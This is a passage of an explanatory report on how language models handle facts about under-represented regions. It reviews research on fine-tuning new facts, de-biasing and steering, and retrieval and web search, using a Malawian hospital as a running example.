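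The labels worked better, as they did for predicting news articles in pretraining. They raised factual accuracy on translated exams by 2.3 points. Both models had trained on the same questions and answers, and a label such as "Brazil" contains no exam facts, so if the gain was not chance, the labelled model must have made better use of what it had learned. The 8-point gain on norms may have a similar cause. Naming a country before answering could work like a prompt that mentions it.

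### Whether fine-tuning can add facts

These results fit a long-standing objection that fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer more easily than it teaches facts. Another worry is that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes the model invent more answers elsewhere. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested both claims on a version of Google's PaLM 2.

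They first measured which facts the model knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. The model may have stored some of these facts without being able to recall them.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had memorised most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. With more training it memorised the rest, and its accuracy on the separate questions fell.

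A simple equation captured most of the effect:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has memorised, and *u* is the share made up of unknown examples it has memorised. Accuracy is the percentage of questions outside the training set that the model answers correctly.

This is a particular problem for regional fine-tuning, which would do the most damage when the training set covers a country the model knows little about, because more of the facts would be unknown to it. Suppose 20% of the facts in a British training set are unknown to the model, and 70% of those in a Malawian one. If the equation held for both sets and the model memorised everything, its accuracy on other questions would be about 41% after the British set and 33% after the Malawian one.

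The result was worse when Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts. With early stopping, it still correctly recalled 96% of the facts it had known well, but this fell to 56% once it had memorised the whole training set.

Stopping training early avoids most of this harm, but the model then learns few of the new facts. This may explain why the regional studies didn't report more damage. Shifa and colleagues made one pass over the Bangladeshi questions, and Yoo and colleagues made three over the Korean ones. Those models probably memorised few unfamiliar facts, although CuCu's many versions of each question would have added repetition.

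The most useful examples were facts the model sometimes got right. With early stopping, training on these alone gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right and 37.5% for unknown ones. A regional team could therefore test its model first and build the fine-tuning set mainly from facts the model recalls unreliably.

### Adding facts with less damage

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem in newer models and then removed most of it. They trained a model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. It learned about 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. Training on only known facts caused no such fall.

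Their remedy, called self-distillation, penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. They first trained it on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained on everything with

loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × divergence from the copy

where the divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the copy's, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

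This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can add facts without much harm, though it is stronger on the harm than on whether the model learned the facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether models had learned new facts with the same questions they had used in training, so a model could score well by memorising the answer to one wording. It might then fail when a nurse in Malawi asks the question differently.

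They also found out why the damage happens. When they taught a model that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, along with many similar facts, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes instead of names, even a million new facts did almost no harm. This suggests that new facts interfere with existing ones about similar things, rather than using up the model's capacity. Teaching a model thousands of facts about African hospitals might therefore do the most damage to the little information it already had about them.

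Shifa and colleagues expected LoRA, the method used on the Bangladeshi questions, to avoid catastrophic forgetting, but in Kaplan and colleagues' tests it did little better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Two other methods change the training text. *MixSD* (2026) traces forgetting to answers written in words the model would be unlikely to use, and rewrites the training material to resemble the model's own output. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) deal with documents that state a fact only once. They randomly replace some of the tokens the model reads but keep the correct next token as the target, so each pass over the document is slightly different. This costs much less than having a strong model write paraphrases, and could suit a ministry report that nobody else has quoted.

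A developer can also fine-tune a model only on what it already knows, rather than try to add facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a training set into separate claims and asked the base model five questions about each one. They removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently, about a fifth of those that required knowledge, and fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the rest.

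In a test that asked for biographies of 500 people, Wikipedia supported 56% of the model's claims, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the model declined to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4, and made only 2,561 supported claims, down from 5,061. A model trained this way would mislead fewer people about Malawi but also give them less information.

If a model can say when Chisomo hospital opened in Chichewa but not in English, fine-tuning on other Malawian questions in both languages might enable it to give the date in English, even if none of those questions mentions the hospital. If the model doesn't know the date in either language, the fine-tuning set has to include it, preferably in several wordings and with protection against forgetting. The developer would then have to do the same for every other hospital in Malawi, because learning one hospital's opening date does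 not help a model work out another's.

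## Algorithmic de-biasing: removing a tilt without adding facts

If a model's answers about Malawi all err in the same direction, a single correction could improve many of them at once. Algorithmic de-biasing tries to make such a correction, whereas fine-tuning has to add facts one by one. Because de-biasing adds no facts, its success depends on what the model has already learned.

### Tilt and ignorance

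A model's errors have a tilt if they lean one way for a particular group, such as overestimates of infant mortality in African countries, while errors from ignorance can go in any direction. If the true rates in four countries are 20, 40, 60 and 80 deaths per 1,000 births and a model answers 70 for all four, its answers are 20 too high on average.

| True rate | Model's answer | Error | Answer minus 20 | New error |
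|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | +50 | 50 | +30 |
| 40 | 70 | +30 | 50 | +10 |
| 60 | 70 | +10 | 50 | −10 |
| 80 | 70 | −10 | 50 | −30 |

The average error is +20, so subtracting 20 from every answer removes the tilt. But the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, only falls from 25 to 20. The model still can't distinguish the four countries, so it gives them all the same answer, and no other single answer would reduce the average size of the errors further.

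Squaring the errors separates the two problems exactly:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

In this example, 900 = 400 + 500. The correction removes the 400 due to the tilt but leaves the 500 due to missing knowledge.

A second model might answer 40, 60, 80 and 100. It has the same tilt, but subtracting 20 makes all four answers right, because the differences between countries were already correct. In both cases, someone needs true figures for at least a few countries to work out that they should subtract 20.

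### Measuring a regional tilt

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, measured tilt with questions that have no factual answer. They gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of 2,000 places and asked for ratings of the residents' intelligence, morality, attractiveness, likability and work ethic, from 0.0 to 9.9. An unbiased model would give every place the same rating, rate at random or refuse. Their bias score is

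*B* = *ρ* × MAD × *a*²

where *ρ* is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, which stands in for living standards. MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and *a* is the share of questions the model answers. A model with a correlation of 0.6 and a MAD of 0.5 scores 0.3 if it always answers, but only 0.075 if it refuses half the time. Averaged over the five topics, Gemini Pro scored 0.54 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.10.

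A model can score close to zero and still rank poor places last. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.01 on intelligence. But when Manvi and colleagues averaged its possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gave each one, instead of taking its top answer, the ratings had a 0.59 correlation with infant survival.

The same thing happened with a much newer model. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, November 2026) applied the score to six decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. All six rated poorer places lower on all five topics. GPT-6 Luna scored close to zero on intelligence because it rated almost everywhere about 5.0, but the small differences between its ratings still followed infant mortality. Differences that small would hardly matter in a conversation, but they could decide the order if a company ranked job applicants by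 such ratings.

The bias score is also a poor guide to what a model knows. With the full prompt, five of the six models ranked places by their actual infant mortality very well, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. GPT-6 Luna, the least tilted model on intelligence, had a correlation of only 0.71. A model may need to know which places are poor to have this kind of tilt, since it could hardly rate them lower if it couldn't identify them.

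Manvi and colleagues also found tilts on factual questions. The models ranked African and Indian locations too low for population density, even though they could give the populations of these areas when asked. That looks like a failure to use facts the models had.

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes FAZE, a test that measures how often a model picks a place without good reason. It consists of 100 forced-choice questions, such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK, with no other information about either. The score is 10 times the share of questions on which the model makes a choice. GPT-3.5 scored 9.5, GPT-4o scored 5.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.5. All these models are now old, and the researchers asked each question only once.

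The FAZE score doesn't depend on which place the model picks. A model that chose the richer country 50 times and the poorer one 50 times would get the maximum score of 10. One that chose the richer country 25 times and otherwise declined to answer would score 2.5, even though only the second model leans towards rich countries. The sample questions also include an instruction to answer in one word, so a high score may partly reflect how well the model follows that instruction.

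In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) provide a better measure for factual questions. They tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age. The questions did not name a country. In languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence because some countries share that answer. The excess was larger in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions.

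Most of these responses still included the correct local answer. The model unnecessarily added the American answer to it in 17.5% of all responses, and replaced it with the American answer in 6.5%. Asking in a country's own language also helps some countries more than others. In Spanish, the models favoured answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina over those for Honduras and Bolivia.

Switching the language of the prompt may do even less to change how favorably models portray a country. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models associated Western countries with credibility and resilience, and that the pattern across countries barely changed between English, Russian and Chinese prompts.

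### Changing the training text or the objective

Training a model on altered copies of sentences can weaken an association. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes the method for gender, where "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen" and the model trains on both. A developer could do the same with nationalities, turning "the Malawian engineer arrived late" into "the British engineer arrived late". The model would be less likely to associate lateness with Malawians.

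Many sentences about a country are true only of that country. Replacing "Malawi" with "Britain" in "the capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" would teach the model that Lilongwe is the capital of Britain. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) shows the same flaw in gender swapping, with a swapped sentence about a man going through menopause. More careful versions block some swaps, such as those that would contradict a person's name. For countries, a developer would have to block swaps in nearly every factual sentence and allow them only in sentences about people's character or ability.

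Another approach adds a penalty to the training objective when the model does worse on one group than another. With *L*_M for the model's loss on text about Malawi and *L*_B for its loss on text about Britain, training could minimise

(*L*_M + *L*_B)/2 + *λ* × |*L*_M − *L*_B|

where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the losses are 3 for Malawi and 2 for Britain, and *λ* is 1. The total is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. If the model learned enough about Malawi to bring that loss down to 2, the total would fall to 2. But if the training text doesn't contain the facts it needs, the only way to reduce the penalty is to get worse at Britain. Raising Britain's loss to 3 brings the total down to 3, so training would favour a model that is worse on Britain and no better on Malawi.

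Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making groups equal by harming the better-off one. Group DRO, the re-weighting method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group, does not encourage this, because raising Britain's loss does not improve the method's objective.

In *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, a survey of de-biasing methods, Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023) warn that changing a model's weights in this way can also damage what it learned in pretraining. Methods that alter the output instead have problems too. A model blocked from using offensive words can still write something prejudiced, and filtering out harmful text can make a model write less about minorities.

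### Adding a direction to a model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is answering, so it needs no further training. To steer a model towards Turkey, for example, researchers can:

1. Run the model on questions that begin with "I live in Turkey" and on the same questions without those words, and record the activations at one layer.
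2. Average the activations for each set of questions and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, *v*.
3. When the model answers a new question, add *α* × *v* to its activations at that layer, where *α* sets the strength.

*Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses the same procedure against prejudice in GPT-2 Large, a much older model, subtracting the average activations for biased sentences from the average for neutral ones.

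Steering can reduce a tilt without removing it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models that tended to switch to standard English when continuing text in that dialect. Steering reduced one measure of this preference by 7 to 21%, compared with 3 to 10% for LoRA fine-tuning. After steering, the models chose the continuation in the matching dialect only 50 to 66% of the time.

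Steering can also test whether a model has facts it doesn't use, because a single vector can't contain thousands of facts about Turkey. If adding it produces correct local answers, most of the information must already have been in the weights. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* tried this on Gemma 2 9B with questions that offered one American answer and one from another country. The table gives the percentage of local answers when the question's language was the only clue, when the researchers added a steering vector, and when the prompt named the country.

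| Questions | Language only | With steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Personal names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Culture, written by an AI model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| Culture, from CulturalBench | 75% | 77% | 86% |

On cities, steering achieved about two thirds of the improvement from naming the country. On CulturalBench, which tests local knowledge more directly, it achieved only about a sixth. The vector seems better at shifting the model's focus to another country than at drawing out specific facts about it.

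The two-option format probably exaggerates the amount of unused knowledge. One option was always American, so a model could do well just by rejecting it, even if it knew nothing about Turkey. The researchers reported a similar improvement when every option came from a different culture, which makes this problem less worrying. Even so, the model got 14% of the CulturalBench questions wrong with the country named and only two options, so it may not have learned those facts.

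Naming the country in the prompt made less difference for larger models. The gap between naming it in English and relying on the local language fell from 35 points for Gemma 2 9B to 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and from 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. In most cases, a single local word in the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap.

### Naming a country or an income level

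The best evidence on income comes from models that match images with text. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2024) used Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of household items from 63 countries, labelled with each household's income. The model ranked the images by how well they matched a prompt such as "This is a photo of cutlery". If the collection had 100 photographs of cutlery, the model's recall was the share of them that appeared in its top 100 images.

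In 35 of 39 countries, prompts translated into a major local language found fewer items from lower-income homes than English prompts did. Adding a country's name to the English prompts, however, raised average recall for lower-income homes from 30% to 42% across 39 countries. Prompts that named Liberia or Cameroon, for example, found photographs of leaves used as toilet paper, which the plain prompt had missed. The model must already have learned something about what these items look like in poor homes.

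Nwatu and colleagues also compared how different additions affected recall on the poorest and richest quarters of the images. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Added to the prompt | Poorest homes | Richest homes |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a poor country | +9.7 | −22.5 |
| Name of a rich country | −2.1 | −5.6 |
| "A poor country" or similar | +7.2 | −15.7 |
| "A rich country" or similar | +2.9 | −6.6 |
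| "A home" or similar | +1.5 | −5.2 |

Naming a poor country raised recall for the poorest homes from about 22% to 31%, but cut it for the richest from about 44% to 22%. This is levelling down, and it went far enough to reverse the gap. Since the two groups are about the same size, the model found fewer items overall.

The loss comes partly from how the researchers used the prompts. "Cutlery from Burundi" is a poor description of cutlery in a rich American home, so the model was right to rank those images lower. A developer could avoid most of the loss by naming a country only when the image probably comes from there, or by combining the results of several prompts. The gain for poor homes was also limited, since the model still missed more than two thirds of their items when the prompt named a poor country.

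Chatbots may also bring up a place named in a prompt when it is irrelevant. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models a user's country along with unrelated requests. Asked for a metaphor about time, one model compared time to a tide in Kiribati. On open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the user's country in 31.7% of its answers when both its hidden instructions and a user profile gave the location, compared with 0.04% when neither did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.8% of answers when only the instructions gave the location, and in 16.0% when only the profile did.

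This happened to users from rich and poor countries alike, and Col and Chan found no significant link between its rate and GDP per person. The rate was highest for Oceania. They tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning two of the models on neutral answers, but this made almost no difference to Llama and made Qwen3 8B worse.

Col and Chan counted only explicit references to a place, so they would have missed a story for a Kenyan user that featured a drought and a mud hut but didn't mention Kenya. Naming a country made stories more stereotyped, according to the language model that compared them for the steering study. Steered stories were less stereotyped and more varied than those from prompts that named the country. A developer might therefore prefer to name the country for factual questions, where accuracy matters most, and use steering for creative writing.

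### Neutral answers to questions with a true difference

A model can also appear unbiased by denying that groups differ. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested this with 16,000 questions, half of which had an answer that differed between groups. One asks whether Togo or Sierra Leone had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010, or whether the two were about equal. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored almost perfectly on two popular fairness tests, but rarely scored above 75% on these questions. A model that treated all groups the same could pass 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks the researchers reviewed, which helps explain the gap.

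Wang and colleagues then added four standard de-biasing prompts, such as a request for an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes. The prompts made three of the larger models worse at recognising true differences in nearly every case. Some models reversed correct answers. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. The main exception was a set of questions about which religious groups had a stronger case for asylum, perhaps because the prompts discouraged models from denying asylum to both groups.

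The effect was larger on questions about values than on questions of fact, but it is still a serious problem for anyone trying to close a knowledge deficit. Infant mortality and income differ greatly between Malawi and Britain, and a health worker may need to know that. FAZE would not detect the harm, since a model that refused to compare any two countries would get a perfect score of zero. When Wang and colleagues gave the opposite instruction, encouraging models to notice differences, the models recognised more of the real ones but also became more likely to report differences that didn't exist.

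### Whether the methods carry over to under-represented societies

Yogarajan and colleagues argue that developers can't just apply standard de-biasing methods to under-represented societies, and use New Zealand as their example. Most of these methods start from a list, such as word pairs to swap or sentences that express a stereotype. Existing lists mostly concern men and women, or groups in the United States, and there is no adequate one for Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people.

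Such a list is hard to make. When researchers tried to build a set of stereotypes for New Zealand, all three annotators agreed on only 35% of the labels. Crowd workers abroad would not help much, because they would lack the local knowledge. Yogarajan and colleagues also say that sensitive Māori data should not leave the country, under the principle that Māori should control data about themselves. Even a good list could teach a model something false, since swapping "Māori" and "European" in a true sentence about who lost land in the nineteenth century would make it untrue.

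One reply is that researchers can adapt the methods with local help. *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (2023) took a standard list of 193 gendered word pairs, added Indian names and translated the resulting sentences into six Indian languages. Yogarajan and colleagues themselves describe a study of Hindi that drew its word lists from an Indian government department. This reply is stronger for India, which has many researchers and annotators, than for a small society with few of either.

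A stronger reply is that some methods need hardly any local data. Naming a country in the prompt requires no list. The steering study also averaged the vectors for several cultures and applied the result to a culture left out of the average. This raised the share of local answers by 4 to 14 points, while naming the country raised it by 26 to 35.

These methods don't need lists or annotators, but they still depend on the model having trained on enough text about a culture. The cultures in the steering study included France, Russia and Turkey, and models have trained on a great deal of text about all three. For a country like Malawi, a model may have learned much less that a prompt or a steering vector could bring out.

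## Retrieval and web search as an alternative to training

Retrieval can give a model a fact that appears nowhere in its training text. Suppose someone types up the ledger page that records the opening of Chisomo District Hospital and adds it to a search system's collection. The model can then give the opening year, 1974, the same day, with no further training. One copy of the page may be enough, which is rarely true in training. The hospital can later correct or withdraw the page, and users can check the answer against it. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly presents retrieval as a remedy for outdated answers and for reasoning that nobody can trace to a source.

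The best demonstration comes from Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*. They took 5,848 of the multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture that Karmim and colleagues had made from Wikipedia, and gave them to Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model. Their retrieval system works in three steps:

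1. It splits the Spanish Wikipedia articles behind the questions into passages of up to 512 tokens.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, the system turns it into numbers in the same way and adds the five closest passages to the model's input.

Retrieval raised the small model's accuracy from 60.2% to 93.4%. Mistral Large, the best general model in the earlier comparison, scored 85.4% without documents on the full set of Spanish questions, so retrieval probably helped the small model more than far more weights would have. On a smaller set of Portuguese questions, the small model's accuracy rose from 53.4% to 93.2% with retrieval.

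The test strongly favours retrieval, because the collection contained the article each question was based on and the system searched only within the right subject, such as music or food. The test also covered only Latin America, so it shows that retrieval can greatly improve answers about that region, but not that it closes the gap with Spain.

Poulenard and colleagues also converted the articles into short three-part statements, such as "Lilongwe, capital of, Malawi". The best system built this way without hints from the test questions scored 89.7%. It added less than a third as much text to the model's input, so each answer takes less computation, but the conversion lost some of the facts.

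### Whether the document exists

A purpose-built collection helps only if it contains the facts needed to answer the question. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared Google search with a collection built from four existing datasets about world cultures. On questions about everyday life in Ethiopia, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.3% right by itself, 62.9% with the best version of the collection and 74.2% with search. The collection lacked many of the facts, and the United States accounted for about a fifth of the entries in one of its four sources and about a quarter in another.

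One question was about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia. Gemini chose Real Madrid when it had no documents, but with web search it correctly chose a club called Ethiopian Coffee. It also answered correctly with some versions of the document collection, even though none of the retrieved texts mentioned the club. With one version, the only retrieved text was about Ethiopian sport in general, which may have led the model to rule out foreign teams. Retrieval can therefore help a model recall a fact it already holds, or eliminate wrong options, without supplying the answer.

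Search also made Gemini more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype when it should have said it was unsure. Nine people from each of ten countries rated stories set in particular countries for how culturally informed they were. Neither search nor the collection made a significant difference to the ratings.

Chen and colleagues found smaller gains from search on *MSQA*, their test of local facts. Web search raised GPT-5.2's score by 4 to 5 points and left DeepSeek-V3.2's unchanged at 18.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 39% on the full test, so this experiment presumably used harder questions or a different set-up. In a separate comparison, search raised the score from 21.1 to 25.9 when the questions were in their original languages, but only from 25.5 to 25.8 when they were in English. That fits their finding that direct English evidence was available for only 43 of the 913 non-English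 questions.

The question writers had to give at least one source address for every answer, so the documents existed. Either the search missed them or the models failed to use them.

### Whether the search finds it

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*. They started with 830 difficult research questions in English and a fixed collection of documents. To change the language of the evidence without changing the facts, they translated the documents containing it into 11 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yorùbá and Zulu, and kept the questions in English.

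When all the evidence for each question was in a single assigned language, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model tested, fell from 64.7% to 42.3% with a search system that compares meanings. Its searches found 54% of the evidence, down from 73%. With a search system that matches keywords, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 17.5%, because few of the words in an English query appear in a Yorùbá document.

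Lu and colleagues also gave three other models all the evidence. Translating the documents then reduced accuracy by 4 to 13 points, compared with 20 to 23 points when the same models had to search for them. Finding the documents was therefore the larger problem, but the models also made worse use of documents in other languages. Translation errors may account for some of the loss, although experts rated the translations above 4 out of 5 on average in every language.

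A model with access to the whole web also has to choose which languages to search in. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks that require clues from at least two languages. One task leads to the town of Čelinac through a church whose only usable name is in French and a person whose only usable name is in Serbian. Ten recent models using Google search got between 33.8% and 69.7% of the tasks right, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest.

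About two thirds of the errors that Zeng and colleagues could classify occurred because the model had not searched in all the necessary languages. Searching only in English or the language of the question explained just 6% of the errors. More often, models tried the wrong language or stopped after finding some of the right ones. The study had no matching single-language tasks, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from language. The tasks are also more contrived than most real questions. Someone asking about a hospital in Malawi would usually need to search only in English and Chichewa.

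Search systems designed around regions may help. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026) describes one such system, but reports that Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese still lagged behind other languages.

### Whose news the models use

When several documents cover the same event, the search also determines whose account the model relies on. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked three search engines and four language models with web search about 1,901 news events in nine countries. They varied the language of the question and the user's apparent location.

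They measured diversity by how often the same outlets appeared in answers to different questions. An effective number of 20 outlets means that outlets repeat as often as they would if the system drew evenly from 20. The table covers local users, meaning people in the country who ask in its language. The last column compares each model's share of domestic outlets with the search engines' average of 41.3%.

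| System | Effective outlets per country | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | −3.6 points |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18 | −11.6 points |
| Google | 24 | |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29 | −9.2 points |
| Grok 3 | 42 | −9.5 points |
| Yahoo | 45 | |
| Bing | 54 | |

For local users, all four models used fewer domestic sources than the average search engine. Results were mixed for other types of users, and GPT-4o mini gave English-speaking tourists more domestic news than the search engines did.

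For local users, Claude and Grok drew on a wider range of outlets than Google, the most widely used search engine. But for questions in English about a single country's events, every model drew on a narrower range than every search engine.

The study measured where news outlets are based and did not check whether the answers were right. A foreign news agency can report a Peruvian election accurately, and a foreign outlet is sometimes the natural source. For example, one event listed under Venezuela was the Trump administration's request to the US Supreme Court about Venezuelan migrants. Such events could lower the share of domestic outlets for every system, but they don't explain why models had a lower share than search engines on the same events. The models are also old and mostly small, so newer ones may use different sources.

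Still, the pattern matters for local facts, because a system that favors large international outlets will miss a clinic closure that only a district newspaper reported.

### Whether models use the right document equally well

Two studies gave models the right document, so that no search was necessary, and reached opposite conclusions about whether regional gaps remain.

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, found that the gap almost disappeared. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to judge 600 statements from the news, half of them true, 100 from each of six regions. The models were given the statement alone, the statement and the ability to look up Wikipedia pages, or the statement and the correct article. The table shows accuracy averaged across the three models. The Global South here means Africa,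 Latin America and the Middle East, and the Global North means North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific.

| What the model had | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | 85.2% | 69.4% | 15.8 points |
| Wikipedia | 64.5% | 43.1% | 21.4 points |
| Correct article | 99.5% | 98.1% | 1.4 points |

Coelho and colleagues report that accuracy was 29.5% higher on average for the Global North. This is the average relative gap across the nine combinations of model and set-up. The average absolute gap was 12.9 percentage points.

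Wikipedia lowered accuracy mainly because two of the models answered "unclear" much more often, which counted as wrong. GPT-4o gave that answer for 396 of the 600 statements, up from 184 without Wikipedia. But it called a true statement false, or a false one true, only 7 times, down from 26. Wikipedia therefore made GPT-4o less useful but more reliable when it gave a verdict. Much of the wider regional gap may consist of "unclear" answers, because Wikipedia often has nothing on a particular news claim.

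The near-perfect scores with the correct article come from an easy test. For false statements, the article was a fact-check by the news agency AFP, so the model only had to find the verdict in it. Even so, these scores are the clearest evidence that retrieval can close a regional gap if it delivers the right document.

Havaldar and Santus, researchers at the financial data company Bloomberg, concluded that gaps persist even when models are given the right document. Their study, *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, covers 2,135 companies in 15 stock indices, including the S&P 500 and Ghana's index. They asked six models multiple-choice questions with four options about each company's headquarters, founding year, industry and key people. They wrote two questions for each fact, such as when a company was founded and which of four companies was founded in a given year.

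The models answered with no document, with the opening paragraph of the company's Wikipedia article, with a misleading paragraph, or with an irrelevant one. The misleading paragraphs came from other companies' articles with the names swapped, so one described Apple as a pharmaceutical company based in New Brunswick, New Jersey.

Havaldar and Santus then grouped the markets by how well each model did without a document. The table shows accuracy on founding years for each model's weakest and strongest groups, without a document and with the correct paragraph. Each figure without a document is the midpoint of the group's range, so the changes are approximate.

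| Model | Weakest markets | Strongest markets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| GPT-5 nano | 54% → 58% | 95% → 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% → 21% | 76% → 85% |
| Llama 70B | 56% → 62% | 88% → 91% |
| Llama 8B | 19% → 25% | 35% → 36% |

GPT-5 had almost no gap left, but Claude Sonnet 4's grew from 54 points to 64. Llama 70B's gap on headquarters barely changed, from 56 points to 53.

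One possible explanation is that Wikipedia's opening paragraphs contain less about companies in small markets. The researchers largely controlled for this by dropping questions when the answer's year, city or surname was missing from the paragraph. This removed 61% of the questions about founding years, 30% about headquarters and 86% about key people. For headquarters, it removed 73% of the Ghanaian questions but only 19% of the American ones, so the test had few Ghanaian companies left. They did not filter the questions about industry.

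The correlation between paragraph length and accuracy was 0.43, which is not statistically significant with 15 indices. A sample this small cannot rule out an effect of length.

A bigger problem is that some scores are too low to be plausible. Guessing would get 25% right, but Claude Sonnet 4 got 21% in its weakest markets even though the paragraph contained the year. By contrast, the small Qwen model in the Latin American study got 93%, even though the system first had to find the passages. On industry, providing the correct paragraph changed accuracy by no more than 1 point compared with providing no document, in every group and for all six models. Yet misleading paragraphs turned 86 to 95% of Claude Sonnet 4's correct answers on industry into wrong ones, so the model was clearly using what it read.

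These figures would make sense if the tables meant to show answers given with the correct paragraph accidentally contained answers given without any paragraph. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, though it does acknowledge another unexplained result, that GPT-5 scored below GPT-5 mini overall. Unless the figures have another explanation, the study is weak evidence that regional gaps remain even when a model is given the right document.

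Its results on misleading documents are more believable. On questions about founding years, misleading documents turned 59 to 68% of GPT-5's correct answers into wrong ones, and 76 to 87% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Irrelevant paragraphs changed at most 2% of GPT-5's correct answers to these questions, but 64 to 80% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

Following a false document can be reasonable, since the models were told to use the context if it was helpful and were given no reason to distrust it. A model that always kept its own answer when a document contradicted it couldn't learn Chisomo's opening date from the ledger. Havaldar and Santus conclude that models are more fragile where they know less, but their results are mixed. Misleading paragraphs changed 62% of GPT-5 nano's correct answers about founding years in its weakest markets and 31% in its strongest. But they changed only 27% of GPT-5's correct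 answers about headquarters in its weakest markets, compared with 58% in its strongest.

### Finding the hospital's opening date

If the model never learned the date, retrieval is a much better remedy than training, but only once someone has typed up the ledger so that a search can find the date in it.

Retrieval can find a rare date even if only one ministry report contains it, provided that the search system can read the PDF and ranks it highly enough. The report may be hard to find if many other hospitals have similar names or if the scan is poor. But fixing the search for one collection of reports would help with questions about every hospital it covers.

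If the model gives the date only in Chichewa, retrieval can help by finding a Chichewa page for a user who asks in English. This still depends on training, because the embedding model has to match the English question to the Chichewa page and the language model has to understand that page. Both models will tend to be worst in the languages with the least training text.

Retrieval also helps only if the model searches, and some systems let the model decide when to do so. That decision may be unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that when models reported more than 90% confidence on *MSQA*, most were right only 20 to 50% of the time. A model that is confident in a wrong answer may never search for the right one. Developers can avoid this by requiring a search for every factual question, but this makes answers slower and more expensive.
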